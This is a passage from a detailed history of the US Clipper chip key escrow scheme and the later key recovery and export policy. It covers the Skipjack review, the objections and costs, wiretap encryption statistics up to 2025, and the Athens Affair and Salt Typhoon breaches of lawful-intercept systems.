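Every chip also contained the same secrets, including the family key. A laboratory that managed to open one could have helped people build devices without escrow and used the family key to track other people's phones, harming both the government and users.

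To reassure the public, NIST invited five outside experts to review Skipjack. Ernest Brickell came from Sandia National Laboratories, Denning from Georgetown, and the other three from industry. One of those three, David Maher of AT&T, was helping to put the chip into the company's phone. The reviewers met NSA staff for three days in June 1993, worked separately for a few weeks, and met again in July. Brickell and colleagues reported on 28 July that they saw no significant risk that anyone could break the cipher by trying every key or by finding a shortcut.

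The panel estimated that one processor of a Cray supercomputer would need more than 400 billion years to try every key. A hypothetical machine with 1.2 billion one-dollar chips could do it in a year. The panel also compared Skipjack with DES, whose key was 24 bits shorter. If the cost of computing halved every eighteen months, breaking Skipjack would cost as much as breaking DES did in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years. By the same rule, a machine to break Skipjack would cost in about 2034 what EFF's DES-breaking machine cost in 1998.

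A shortcut is a flaw in the cipher that lets an attacker find the key faster than by trying every possible key. The panel checked whether Skipjack's output looked random, whether certain keys were weak, and whether the cipher had a symmetry like the one that halves the work of searching for a DES key. It also tried differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker studies how a difference between two inputs affects the difference between their outputs. The panel found no weakness in any of these tests.

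The panel acknowledged the limits of its work. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. The outside experts had about five weeks, so they mainly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. They also ran several tests of their own, some on NSA computers with help from NSA staff. Their report gave good reason to doubt that Skipjack had an obvious trapdoor, but it was not a substitute for years of attack by independent cryptographers. The interim report also covered only the cipher and did not assess the checksum. NSA staff had briefed the panel on the LEAF, but the panel left the wider system for a later report.

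The public could test the panel's conclusions once the NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Within a day, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir had found an attack on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds. Within months, they and Alex Biryukov had extended the attack to 31 rounds, using a variant of differential cryptanalysis that rules out any key that would produce a difference known to be impossible. This attack was only slightly faster than trying every key. A 2002 paper claimed to break the full cipher, but a 2009 paper co-written by the same researcher acknowledged that no attack on all 32 rounds was known.

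The panel was therefore right that Skipjack would protect callers and that publishing the cipher would not endanger them. But within months of its publication, public researchers had found an attack on all but one of its rounds, which showed that its margin of safety was thin. The 1993 report contains no such warning. Clipper's buyers had to trust that the cipher was strong, because the programme had ended by the time anyone could check it independently.

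### The store of keys

The designers could have lengthened the checksum, limited failed attempts or, if they had given up on enforcing escrow, published the cipher. None of these changes would have removed the need to store the keys somewhere. In 2011, Blaze put the growing database of users' keys first among the problems that would have made the scheme unworkable however well the government built it. Unlike the short checksum, the database endangered users, particularly those who would never be wiretapped.

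Without escrow, an eavesdropper has to attack each phone or call separately, but escrow would have let someone who copied the right files decode the calls of every registered phone. The files would also have been small. A key component and a chip identifier together take up 14 bytes, so each agency's records for a million chips would have been about 14 megabytes, or ten floppy disks.

A thief needed both agencies' key components, along with the key numbers, the family key and recordings of the calls. The two-person safes and the computers used only for handling keys would have been very difficult for an outsider to defeat. A foreign intelligence service with years to work and an informer in each agency would have had a better chance, and the strongest reason to try. The planned move of the components from safes to networked computers would also have let attackers reach them without opening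 a safe.

The danger would have grown as more people used Clipper. In the first year, a thief would have gained access to a few thousand phones, mostly government ones. If Clipper had become the normal way to encrypt calls, as the government hoped, the same theft would have exposed the calls of companies, lawyers and families.

Other escrow arrangements would still leave attackers a target. If the police had received only session keys, the agencies would have had just as much to guard. A single master key for all phones would have been easier to guard than millions of separate keys, but losing it would have been far worse. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 1997), a report by eleven specialists including Blaze and Diffie, examined the risks of government-access schemes in general.

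Clipper would also have been hard to repair after a theft of escrowed keys. A thief could have copied the keys and left the originals in place, so the agencies might not have noticed. If they did find out, every affected phone would have needed a new chip, which would not have protected calls the thief had already recorded.

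## Why companies and the public refused Clipper

Most opposition to Clipper began before anyone outside the government had measured its short checksum, and a longer checksum would not have resolved the objections. Critics doubted that criminals would use the chip, that buyers would pay for it and that foreign customers would accept it. They also distrusted the people who would hold the keys and suspected that the voluntary scheme would later become compulsory. Officials replied to all of these objections, and some of their replies were good.

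### What the commenters wrote

The fullest record of the early objections is the set of comments on the draft standard, which NIST sorted and counted. More than 80% of the comments from industry and individuals repeated points that EFF had made. EFF had also forwarded most of the individuals' comments, so they are weaker evidence of independent opinion than those from the 22 industry organisations. These 22 included several large computer-industry organisations, four trade associations and two professional societies, but they were a small group that chose to comment, so their views cannot be taken to represent the whole industry.

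| Objection | Industry organisations (of 22) | Individuals (of 276) |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the escrow system were missing | 19 | 213 |
| The cipher was secret | 15 | 193 |
| The system might infringe individual rights | 10 | 199 |
| American firms would lose sales abroad | 8 | 28 |
| The public needed guarantees against a ban on other encryption | 5 | 200 |
| Software would be better than the required hardware | 4 | 7 |
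| The escrow database or the equipment might cost too much | 2 | 9 |
| Criminals were unlikely to use it | 1 | 20 |

Individuals raised four objections about two hundred times each, all of them among EFF's points, and the other four fewer than thirty times each. Industry worried more about foreign sales than individuals did, and less about a ban. Hardly anyone mentioned cost, although Blaze later considered it one of the main reasons the scheme could not work. The draft covered only federal purchases, so private commenters may have seen little reason to work out what the chip would cost them.

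Seven government organisations also complained about the missing details. When they wrote, the public did not know who would hold the keys or how police would obtain them. NIST answered that these questions were outside the scope of a technical standard and that the law did not require it to consult the public on them. The procedures for releasing keys came out only with the approved standard, so the public could not comment on them before the decision.

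### Whether criminals would use it

An obvious objection was that nobody planning a crime would choose a phone that the government had announced it could decode.

The administration defended Clipper by comparing three options, according to the National Research Council, which cites Senate testimony by NIST's Raymond Kammer in May 1994. The government could do nothing and let products that defeated wiretaps spread, support weak encryption that would leave personal and business information poorly protected, or support strong encryption with escrow. Officials hoped that escrowed products would satisfy honest buyers and so shrink the market for other products, and that many criminals would then use escrowed products because they were convenient.

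Denning, who had helped review Skipjack, became the best-known defender of this position outside the government. In *The Clipper Chip Will Block Crime*, a 1994 Newsday article, she argued that if encryption without escrow became universal, investigators could not listen to criminals' conversations even with a court order. She thought Americans should not accept that in exchange for a kind of privacy they had never had on the telephone.

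The official view of criminals was fairly realistic. Drug dealers, the targets of most wiretaps, had every reason to expect one, yet they went on talking on ordinary phones. But the argument from convenience works only if escrowed phones are the ones people usually come across, and even AT&T sold alternatives. By early 1996, its secure telephone line had four models:

- Model C had only the Clipper chip.
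- Model F had only a cipher of AT&T's own, which the company could export.
- Model P had that cipher and another AT&T cipher that the company could not export.
- Model S had all three.

At the start of each call, the two phones negotiated a cipher that both could use. Two criminals could therefore avoid escrow by buying two Model Ps from AT&T. A careless buyer, though, might have bought a Model S without knowing it contained the Clipper chip, because AT&T did not feature the chip in its product literature.

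Critics had expected criminals to encrypt as soon as they could, and officials had expected encryption without escrow to cripple wiretaps. Later figures count against both predictions. In 2011, Blaze looked at the latest annual report on American wiretaps, which covered 3,194 cases. Police had encountered encryption in six of them, and it never prevented them from obtaining the evidence. Blaze's explanation is that police who target one person can usually find the unencrypted conversation, or the key, on some computer along the way. The figures do not show what would have happened if every phone in 1993 had come with unbreakable encryption.

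### What the chip cost

A government technical note dated 30 April 1993, *Clipper Chip Technology*, priced a Clipper chip at $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed. Stewart (1993), in *clip.txt on NIST ftp*, told a mailing list the same day that the note had appeared on NIST's server, and wondered whether ordinary people would be able to buy the unprogrammed version. An unprogrammed chip would have been of little use to them, since a chip received its keys only when the contractor programmed it.

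The $26 price applied to orders of 10,000. *Seeking Clipper/Telephone Cost Estimates* (1994), by a graduate student revising an article on the cost of wiretapping, repeats that price and reports a rival developer's claim that it could sell a comparable chip without wiretap support for $10. The rival had an interest in naming a low figure. If the claim was right, wiretap support added $16 to the price of each chip.

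Whether $26 was a lot depended on the product. AT&T's Clipper phones sold for over $1,000, so the chip made up less than 3% of the price, and removing it would not have made them cheap. Most of the price came from the rest of the device, which had to digitise speech and send it over an ordinary telephone line.

The chip's price mattered much more for computers. Ben Stolz, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, gave a rule of thumb that a part costing n dollars added 3n to 4n dollars to the final price of a machine. By that rule, a $26 Clipper chip would have added $78 to $104 to the price of each computer, and the rival's $10 chip would have added $30 to $40. A company that put Clipper into a million computers would have paid $26 million for the chips. With encryption software, it would have paid once to write the program and almost nothing for each copy.

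Software could also handle telephone speech. AT&T's phone sent speech at 4,800 bits a second, so a call needed only 75 of Skipjack's 64-bit encryptions a second, which a personal computer of the time could do easily. In 1995 Philip Zimmermann, who had written the popular email encryption program PGP, released PGPfone, a free program that let two people with computers and modems hold an encrypted conversation.

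NIST answered that agencies would buy escrowed equipment as their old equipment wore out, and that the extra cost would then be negligible compared with that of other devices giving equivalent protection. This was reasonable for an agency replacing one device with another, but it did not address buyers who could do without a device. NIST also said it would look for a way to do key escrow in software. It had invited the software industry to help in August 1993, and several organisations had shown interest.

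NIST acknowledged that escrow was hard to enforce in software because software is easy to change. A user could edit the program to leave out the Law Enforcement Access Field, and anyone who took the program apart could learn how Skipjack worked. The government therefore needed hardware to enforce escrow, although users could encrypt with software alone. Buyers would have paid for tamper-resistant hardware that served mainly to stop them from removing the police access.

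### Customers abroad

Eight of the 22 industry organisations told NIST that the standard would make American computer companies less competitive in foreign markets. A bank in Frankfurt, for example, had little reason to buy a product when two US government offices held its keys.

NIST replied that companies could keep making other encryption products for private customers. It added that American firms and individuals working abroad could already get escrowed products under an export licence, and that the administration was considering broader exports. But the industry's complaint was about foreign buyers, and for them NIST could offer only the administration's review of export policy.

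The safeguards also meant less to foreigners. The main protection for Americans at home was that police needed a court order to listen, but the NSA gathers intelligence abroad under different rules. The agency told the National Research Council that its access to escrowed keys would be "tied to collection against legitimate foreign intelligence targets", and that the key holders would need some assurance that the collection was authorised. A foreign ministry, or a company that dealt with one, could easily be such a target. The council thought foreign governments were very unlikely to buy the equipment, since the US government had announced that it could decode the calls.

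Key escrow was a bigger problem for computers and software than for the telephones, which the government was buying for its own staff. An American software company would have had to sell one product at home and another abroad, or persuade foreign customers to accept American key holders.

### Trust in the cipher and the key holders

Fifteen industry organisations objected to the secret cipher, Skipjack. NIST replied that escrow depended on keeping it secret, and assured them that it contained "no trap doors or any known weaknesses". Buyers had to trust the government and five reviewers on this.

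The choice of key holders raised a similar problem. Both escrow agencies, NIST and the Treasury, belonged to the executive branch, as did the police who would ask them for keys. NIST had also written the standard, and the Treasury ran law-enforcement agencies, including the Secret Service and the Customs Service. The National Research Council describes an escrow agent in ordinary business as a disinterested outsider who follows rules set by the parties and is legally liable for mistakes. In Clipper, the government set the rules and held the keys, and users could not change the arrangement or ask for their own keys.

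NIST offered little defense of the choice of key holders. It said that the Attorney General was responsible for that choice and that the standard's technical benefits did not depend on it. It also passed on the Justice Department's assurance that the standard was fully consistent with privacy rights, because officials could decode a call only when the law already allowed them to intercept it.

Denning gave a better answer by comparing Clipper with the ordinary telephone. A corrupt police officer could tap an ordinary phone from a basement junction box. With a Clipper phone, the officer would also have had to get past both escrow agencies, and would have left a record. Businesses had reason to want protection from eavesdropping. Landau and colleagues report that in the 1970s Soviet intelligence systematically listened to IBM executives' calls on the company's private microwave network. Clipper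 phones would have prevented this without requiring IBM to put much trust in Treasury officials.

The official position was weakest on what would happen if the safeguards failed. The wiretap law let people sue over an illegal tap and ask a court to exclude the recordings. The key-release procedures added no rights, and breaking them was not grounds for excluding evidence from an otherwise lawful tap. *The Metaphor Is the Key* (1995), a legal study of Clipper by University of Miami law professor Michael Froomkin, pointed out this gap. The Justice Department could discipline its own staff, but a user whose key had leaked had no clear claim against the agency that lost it.

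Landau and colleagues, whose panel included supporters and opponents of Clipper, did not agree on whether the standard was appropriate. They thought the dispute was partly about costs but more about values, such as how to weigh protection from criminals against privacy from everyone, including the government. This helps explain why NIST's technical replies persuaded so few people. Better safes and logs could reassure people who feared a dishonest clerk, but did little for those who objected to the government having the key at all.

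### Whether it would stay voluntary

Some commenters feared that Clipper was a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration had promised not to propose a ban.

The law supported NIST on the first point. In October 1994 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, concluded that the government would need new legislation to make anyone use Clipper beyond federal computer systems. A president could not have required it by order, but a later administration, not bound by the promise, could have asked Congress for the law.

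People also had reason to worry that the government would eventually restrict other encryption, since criminals could otherwise buy it to avoid wiretaps. In August 1995 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, published FBI files it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. One of them, a briefing document from early 1993, before the public announcement, shows that the agencies had concluded that technical solutions would work only if all encryption products included them, and that this would require legislation. The document does not prove that the White House intended to ask for such a law, and the administration never did, but it does show that the commenters' fear was reasonable.

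Froomkin examined what would have happened if Congress had made key escrow compulsory. He thought the voluntary scheme raised few constitutional problems because nobody had to use it, but a compulsory one would have raised several. It might have conflicted with the First Amendment by controlling the form in which people could speak to one another, and with the Fourth by taking everyone's keys before anyone was under suspicion. He also considered whether it would amount to forced self-incrimination under the Fifth. He thought the outcome was uncertain. Courts would probably reason by analogy, and the answer would depend on whether a judge thought encryption was more like a language, a safe, a house or a car. The government has much more power to regulate cars than to regulate what people say or keep at home.

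Froomkin was more critical of the government's method. The administration was trying to use a purchasing standard and its own spending to shape what private companies made and sold, without asking Congress or issuing a binding rule. This kept the scheme lawful but made it hard to challenge in court, since nobody could show that the standard had compelled them to do anything.

### The poll, the petition and the sales

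In January 1994, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a public-interest group, sent the president a letter asking him to withdraw the Clipper proposal. Diffie and Hellman were among the experts who signed it. The group then invited the public to sign by email and collected more than 40,000 signatures. That was unusually many for an online petition at the time, but it shows only how strongly some internet users felt, since signing took one short message and the petition offered no way to express support for the proposal.

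A Time/CNN poll, published in Time in March 1994, came closer to measuring general opinion. The polling company Yankelovich Partners interviewed 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds said protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the ability of police to wiretap. After interviewers told them about the Clipper chip, 80% said they opposed it.

In a random sample of 1,000, chance alone would rarely shift such results by more than about three percentage points. The wording could have mattered more, because many respondents were probably hearing about the chip for the first time and knew only what the interviewer told them. Even so, a different description would have had to change the minds of three in eight opponents to produce an even split. The poll also measured opinion rather than demand, and few opponents of Clipper would have paid over $1,000 for any telephone encryptor.

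Sales are the best evidence of what buyers wanted. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 secure telephone units by early 1996, across all four models. The Clipper-only model sold mainly to US government customers. If the government bought all 9,000 units it had planned to, that order made up 60% to 90% of those sales. According to Blaze, no other company ever produced a full product based on the system.

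The escrow offices would have been expensive to run for so few phones. Even if all 15,000 units had contained a Clipper chip, NIST's estimate of $16 million a year would have come to more than $1,000 per phone each year, about the price of the phone. With a million phones, it would have been $16 per phone. The offices also held keys for Capstone chips, so phones would not have accounted for the whole cost.

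Capstone did much better than Clipper because of one customer, the Defense Department. By 1996 the NSA had asked for bids on 750,000 cards containing Capstone for the department's message system. The department had less reason than a private company to object to escrow, since the keys stayed within its own government.

Private companies also accepted spare keys when they held the keys themselves. For years, banks had bought systems that let them recover old encrypted files. Nortel's Entrust, a product for company networks, let an administrator open every employee's encrypted files, even after the employee had left. Companies needed these systems because employees lose keys, leave and die. Clipper offered buyers no such recovery, and four industry organisations had told NIST that it met no user's need.

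### Which objections would have been fatal alone

The doubt that criminals would use Clipper phones was a reason for the government to abandon the scheme, but not for an honest buyer to refuse the phone. It defeated Clipper's purpose only if escrowed phones remained rare.

The government could have reduced the distrust by moving one set of keys to the courts or a private custodian, giving users a right to sue over leaks, and asking Congress to write the safeguards into law. Those changes might have won over some companies. Publishing the cipher would have won over more, but then the government could not have enforced escrow.

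Foreign refusal alone would have kept Clipper out of most American software and computers, because manufacturers wanted to sell the same product everywhere, but a telephone sold only in the United States could still have used it.

Of the objections to Clipper, cost comes closest to being enough to defeat it alone. Blaze argues that even if the government had solved the technical problems and earned the public's trust, the market would never have accepted a system that made encryption expensive again just as software was making it cheap. He probably overstates the importance of hardware. The $26 price was for small orders and would have fallen with mass production, and phone makers later built security chips into ordinary handsets without driving customers away. But those chips protected the phone's owner. Clipper buyers would have paid extra for a feature that served the police, while software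 without that feature cost almost nothing.

Blaze also thinks key escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism than the one he defeated. He was an early critic writing with hindsight, but his two main reasons, the cost of the hardware and the danger of a growing store of keys, have nothing to do with the checksum. The fear of compulsion was different, because the promise to keep Clipper voluntary helped make the scheme fail. A law requiring escrow might have overcome the cost and driven the alternatives out of the shops. Without one, officials had to persuade buyers to choose escrowed phones, and the main buyer they persuaded was the government.

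## Later key recovery plans, and what happened to systems with built-in access

After private buyers turned Clipper down, the government turned to manufacturers. American companies could sell any encryption at home but needed permission to export it. From 1995 to 1998, officials offered easier export permission to companies that would build in a spare way to obtain the key. By 1996 officials were calling this key recovery, and a private company or the user's own employer could now hold the spare key.

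### The export licence

Until the end of 1996, American law classed strong encryption as a munition. A company needed a State Department licence to export it, and Blaze recalls that even offering a free program for download required one. The National Research Council reported that some licences covered repeated sales, but that the State Department generally licensed strong encryption one transaction at a time.

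Weak encryption was easier to export. Once the government had checked a product, a company could freely export software that used the commercial cipher RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key. By 1996 someone had broken a 40-bit key in about a week with a single workstation.

The controls affected Americans too. Software companies wanted to sell one product everywhere, so many weakened the version they sold at home. The National Research Council also found that licensing decisions could take months or years, while a sale could close in days or weeks. Officials could therefore slow the spread of strong encryption inside the United States without asking Congress to restrict it.

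In 1994 Representative Maria Cantwell introduced a bill to move mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department's export list, which covers civilian goods with military uses. The software industry supported her. National security officials wanted to keep encryption under the arms-export law, which let them judge each export to any country and keep their reasons classified. The bill never passed, though the administration promised a study of the foreign market. The council sympathised with Cantwell's aim but pointed out that changing the list would not have automatically freed any product from export controls.

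### Escrow in software

The administration's first offer, in 1995, was to let companies export software with keys of up to 64 bits as easily as 40-bit software, provided that an approved escrow agent held the keys. Trying every 64-bit key takes 16.8 million times as long as trying every 40-bit key. Buyers would no longer need a special chip, the cipher would be unclassified, and a private company could hold the keys.

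NIST held workshops on the details in September and December 1995. The National Research Council reprints the draft criteria from November. The main ones were:

- The software would not encrypt anything until an escrow agent had its key. The US government had to certify the agent, or a foreign government with a formal agreement with Washington.
- Each encrypted message had to identify the agent and the key.
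- The agent's key had to open messages the software received as well as those it sent.
- Police could recover many keys during an authorised period without making a new request for each.
- The software would work only with other products that met the criteria, and not with a copy whose escrow feature someone had disabled.
- The key could not exceed 64 bits, and the software could not encrypt a message several times over to gain strength.

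The fifth criterion had the same purpose as the check on Clipper's Law Enforcement Access Field, but it was much harder to enforce because, as NIST had already acknowledged, users could easily alter software. Officials defended the 64-bit limit by saying that foreign users might find a way around the escrow. If they did, the government could still hope to find the key by trying every possible one. At the speed of EFF's 1998 machine, that would have taken about 6.6 years, or about 24 days with a hundred machines. Buyers were therefore asked to accept both a spare key held by someone else and a shorter key than Clipper's.

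Trusted Information Systems, a security company, proposed a better design, a data recovery centre that held no users' keys. The software would encrypt each session key with the centre's public key and attach the result to the message. On a valid request, the centre would decrypt that one session key and release it. This would have given police access to particular messages, as one of Clipper's industry critics had wanted. The drawback was that the centre's own private key could open every message prepared for it, so a thief needed to steal only that key.

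The cryptographer Adi Shamir suggested depositing only part of each key. With a 256-bit key, the escrow agent might hold 216 bits and the user would keep the other 40 private. Police with the deposited bits would still have had to search for each key's remaining 40 bits. That search would be practical for one suspect but would take a great deal of computing for a whole population.

Officials said in early 1996 that they would settle the criteria soon. In May they circulated a draft plan that appeared to combine key escrow with the system for certifying public keys, which internet users would need for digital signatures and online trade. Merging the two might have made it hard for people to get one without the other.

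### What the National Research Council advised

The council published its own study that year. Thirteen of the sixteen committee members had clearance to see classified material, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy properly without that material. The full committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages.

The National Research Council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, advised against any law restricting encryption within the United States, partly because a ban on unescrowed products would be easy to evade. It recommended relaxing export controls but not abolishing them. It recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES easily, and sell stronger products abroad to approved firms that promised to provide decrypted information on a lawful request. Those firms could hold their own keys.

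On escrow, the committee recommended that the government try it out for its own communications instead of promoting it aggressively to everyone else. It gave four reasons:

- No one had run escrow on a large scale, particularly across borders.
- The people with most to hide would have the most reason to get around it.
- Imposing one solution could hold back new products while the technology was changing quickly.
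- No one knew whether the market would accept it, which the committee considered the most important point.

The committee also distinguished between files and telephone calls, which explains much of what had gone wrong with Clipper. Businesses had reason to keep spare keys to their files, and police could expect to benefit from those keys. But hardly anyone needs a spare key to a call, because both people have already heard it, so police could not expect users to adopt spare keys for calls by choice.

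For calls, the committee suggested protecting the radio link between a mobile phone and the network. The carrier would decrypt the call when it reached the ground station, where police could tap it with a court order. If this gave ordinary callers adequate security, fewer would want devices that encrypted calls all the way from one phone to the other. Mobile networks did develop roughly this way, which let police keep listening through the carriers but also let anyone who broke into a carrier listen.

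In its advice on DES, the committee expected 56-bit keys to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, because only very well-funded organisations could search for them, but EFF's machine broke one only two years later.

### Key recovery in return for a licence

Vice President Al Gore announced a new policy on encryption exports on 1 October 1996. Under the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), companies could export 56-bit products for up to two years if they committed to building and selling products with key recovery. Each company had to file a plan with milestones, and the government would renew its six-month licence if it had met them. Companies could export products that already had key recovery with keys of any length. After two years, exports of 56-bit products without key recovery would stop.

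This was a large retreat from Clipper. A trusted party would hold the spare key, and that party could sometimes be part of the user's own organisation. Gore repeated that Americans could use any encryption within the United States. He also promised to seek penalties for improper release of keys. Froomkin had criticised Clipper for lacking this kind of legal protection. At the end of December the Commerce Department took over control of commercial encryption from the State Department.

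Dozens of companies filed plans, including some of the largest makers of hardware and software. The filings show that these companies valued the right to export 56-bit products. They are little evidence of whether the companies expected customers to want key recovery, because a company received the licence in return for a plan and did not have to show that anyone had bought the resulting products.

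### The technical case against key recovery

In May 1997 Abelson and colleagues published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what any system would need in order to meet police demands for access, rather than looking for a flaw in one design. Police wanted this access to cover nearly all encrypted communications and to be available without the user's knowledge, within about two hours, at any time of day or night.

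Key recovery would need a second way to get every key, which a careful user would otherwise not leave. Once two phones have discarded a session key, someone who later steals one of them cannot decode an old recording, a property called forward secrecy. Key recovery removes this protection because someone has to keep the key, or the means to rebuild it, for as long as the police might want it.

People would also have to run the second route. Abelson and colleagues described a world of thousands of products, thousands of recovery agents and many thousands of police agencies, in countries with different laws. An agent would have about two hours to decide whether a request from an unfamiliar officer was genuine. Clipper had needed four officers, two agencies and several safes to protect a few thousand phones, and its procedures could not have worked at that speed for millions of users. Looser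 procedures would have made it easier for a corrupt or deceived employee to release a key.

Finally, users would have faced higher prices and slower product development because of all this, though they had no need for spare keys to their communications. The specialists accepted that companies could sensibly recover their own stored files. Such a system can be slow and local, and its operators already have a right to the data.

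The specialists argued that key recovery would be risky and costly at a large scale, but they did not prove that it could never work safely. Supporters could reply that banks and governments already guard very dangerous secrets. But nobody had built a system for the public that met the police requirements, and the specialists reasonably argued that the people asking for one should have to show that it could be secure.

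### The end of the licence bargain

On 16 September 1998, before the two years were up, Gore announced that the administration would drop its main condition and let companies export 56-bit products without a key recovery plan. EFF, a civil-liberties group, had broken DES two months earlier, so the government had been asking companies for a long-term commitment in return for permission to export a cipher that could already be broken.

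*Encryption (Section 742.15)*, a 1999 review by the Bureau of Export Administration, still defended the remaining export controls and disputed the industry's claim that foreign competitors were taking over. A survey had found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries in 1997, compared with 963 American ones, and officials thought the American products were generally better. But they conceded that few customers checked the quality of the encryption, and that some foreign sellers used the American controls in their advertising. These admissions weakened the case, because a customer who judged by the advertised key length would prefer the foreign product.

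In the 1998 financial year the bureau received 1,753 licence applications for encryption. It approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the other 165 without a decision. The low refusal rate may mean that the rules were mild, but companies also had little reason to apply for exports they expected the government to refuse. The numbers don't show how many products companies had weakened or never built.

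In September 1999 the administration announced that it would loosen encryption export controls more generally, and the new rules followed in January 2000. Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000), companies could sell any encryption product to businesses and individuals around the world, and retail products to foreign governments, without a licence. In October the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the remaining distinction between government and private customers in the European Union and eight other countries. Blaze, who considers the export rules the government's main leverage, dates the end of key escrow to this relaxation. Manufacturers could now build strong encryption into ordinary products, so the government had nothing left to offer them in return for access to keys.

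### Did encryption defeat the police?

Officials warned throughout the 1990s that encryption without key escrow would cripple wiretaps. The US courts report each year how many criminal wiretaps there were and in how many police encountered encryption, so this prediction can be partly checked.

For more than a decade, the prediction that encryption would block wiretaps looked wrong. The Mercatus Center (2016), a research centre at George Mason University, counted 32,539 wiretap orders from 2001 to 2014. Police encountered encryption in 147 of them and failed to decipher it in 15, the first in 2012. The 2010 report, on which Blaze based his optimistic account, falls in this period.

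The later figures are very different. The table combines federal and state wiretaps. The 2010 row comes from Blaze, the 2015 row from the courts' report, as quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016), and the 2020 totals from the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder. The last two rows are sums of the federal and state figures that the U.S. Courts published for 2024 and those in their *Wiretap Report 2025*, the latest edition.

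| Year | Wiretaps that met encryption | Of these, police could not decipher |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 6 | 0 |
| 2015 | 13 | 11 |
| 2020 | 398 | 383 |
| 2024 | 608 | 533 |
| 2025 | 525 | 486 |

Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, and encryption defeated the police in 28% of them, compared with none in 2010. The true share is probably higher, because prosecutors had sent the courts no data on 329 of the wiretaps. Among the wiretaps with data, it was about 35%.

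The most likely cause is that ordinary products began to include encryption. In the 1990s a criminal who wanted encryption had to buy a special phone or install a program. WhatsApp finished rolling out end-to-end encryption to all its users in 2016, so a drug dealer who uses it gets strong encryption without thinking about it. The officials who promoted Clipper were right that people use whatever is convenient, but the products that became convenient had no escrow.

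Blaze's reassurance no longer holds for wiretaps, but his broader point, that police can usually get a suspect's conversations another way, may still be right. An investigation can succeed even if police cannot decipher a wiretap, since agents may seize a phone, recruit an informer or read a backup. Police made 5,633 arrests linked to wiretaps in 2025, 3% more than in 2024, although judges authorised 24% fewer wiretaps. The courts do not report how many of those arrests depended on decrypted messages, so the arrest figures do not show how much police lost to encryption.

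### What the wiretap figures leave out

The FBI has long argued that the wiretap figures understate the problem. *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (The Intercept, 2015) reports that Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, told a meeting that year that agents do not bother to seek a wiretap when they expect a suspect to use an encrypted device. Her point is plausible, because judges authorised 58% fewer wiretaps in 2025 than in 2015, as one would expect if agents were giving up on them. But wiretaps fell for other reasons too. The Drug Enforcement Administration, whose authorisations fell from 1,157 to 416 in one year, attributes the drop to clearing a backlog in 2024. In 2015 neither Hess nor the Justice Department lawyer who appeared with her could say how many investigations encryption had stopped.

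The U.S. Courts' reports also leave out wiretaps under the foreign intelligence law. They cover only live interception, so they do not count locked phones that police seize or stored messages that a company cannot decrypt when it receives a warrant.

Police regard locked phones as one of their biggest problems, but for years they had no reliable count of them. In early 2018 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, said that agents could not open about 7,800 devices in the previous financial year despite having legal authority to search them. In May the FBI admitted that it had counted some devices more than once. The Washington Post reported that the real number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

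The best-known locked phone belonged to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. A judge ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode without limit. Apple refused, arguing that the software could open other phones as well. The Justice Department dropped the case in March 2016 after an outside company found a flaw in the phone and sold the FBI access to it. Each side could claim support from this, since the FBI had managed without Apple but only because the flaw existed.

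### Two break-ins at telephone companies

Critics of key escrow predicted that someone would eventually misuse any access built for the police. The prediction was never tested on the public's escrowed keys because no large store of them ever existed. The closest evidence comes from telephone networks, which have built-in equipment for lawful wiretaps. Carriers can decode the calls they handle, so this equipment copies conversations without needing escrowed keys.

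In Greece, intruders spied on the government using functions built into phone switches to copy calls to the police. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007). From August 2004, shortly before the Athens Olympics, the intruders listened to about a hundred mobile phones on the Vodafone Greece network, including those of the prime minister, senior ministers and officials. Vodafone's switches, made by Ericsson, included the copying functions, but Vodafone had not yet bought the separate software for managing wiretaps, which would have kept a record of each one.

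The intruders installed a hidden program on the switches. The program turned on the copying functions directly and sent a copy of each call to a group of prepaid mobile phones. It left no record in the normal management system because it bypassed that system, and it hid itself from engineers who listed the software on the switch. Radio encryption did not protect the victims because the network had decrypted their calls before the switches copied them.

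In January 2005, the intruders updated their program, which stopped some customers' text messages from arriving. Ericsson's engineers found the hidden program while looking for the cause. Vodafone removed it in March, before the authorities could use it to trace the listeners, and the government told the public in February 2006. No court has established who was responsible.

This case is strong evidence for the critics, because the intruders used the call-copying function built for the police. Without that function in the switch, they would have had to do far more work. Ordinary controls also mattered, because a complete system with independent logs might have exposed the intruders sooner.

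Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required US carriers to be able to isolate a suspect's calls and deliver them to police who have a court order. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, had broken into several carriers and might have reached the systems they use to carry out these orders.

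On 13 November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from American police. By the end of December the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

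Stealing information about police requests is serious in itself, because a foreign intelligence service that knows which numbers the police are tapping can work out which of its agents are under suspicion. But the joint statement did not establish that the hackers had switched on wiretap equipment to listen to calls, as the intruders in Greece had done. They had broken into the wider networks, and much of what they took, including the call records, would have been there even without a wiretap law.

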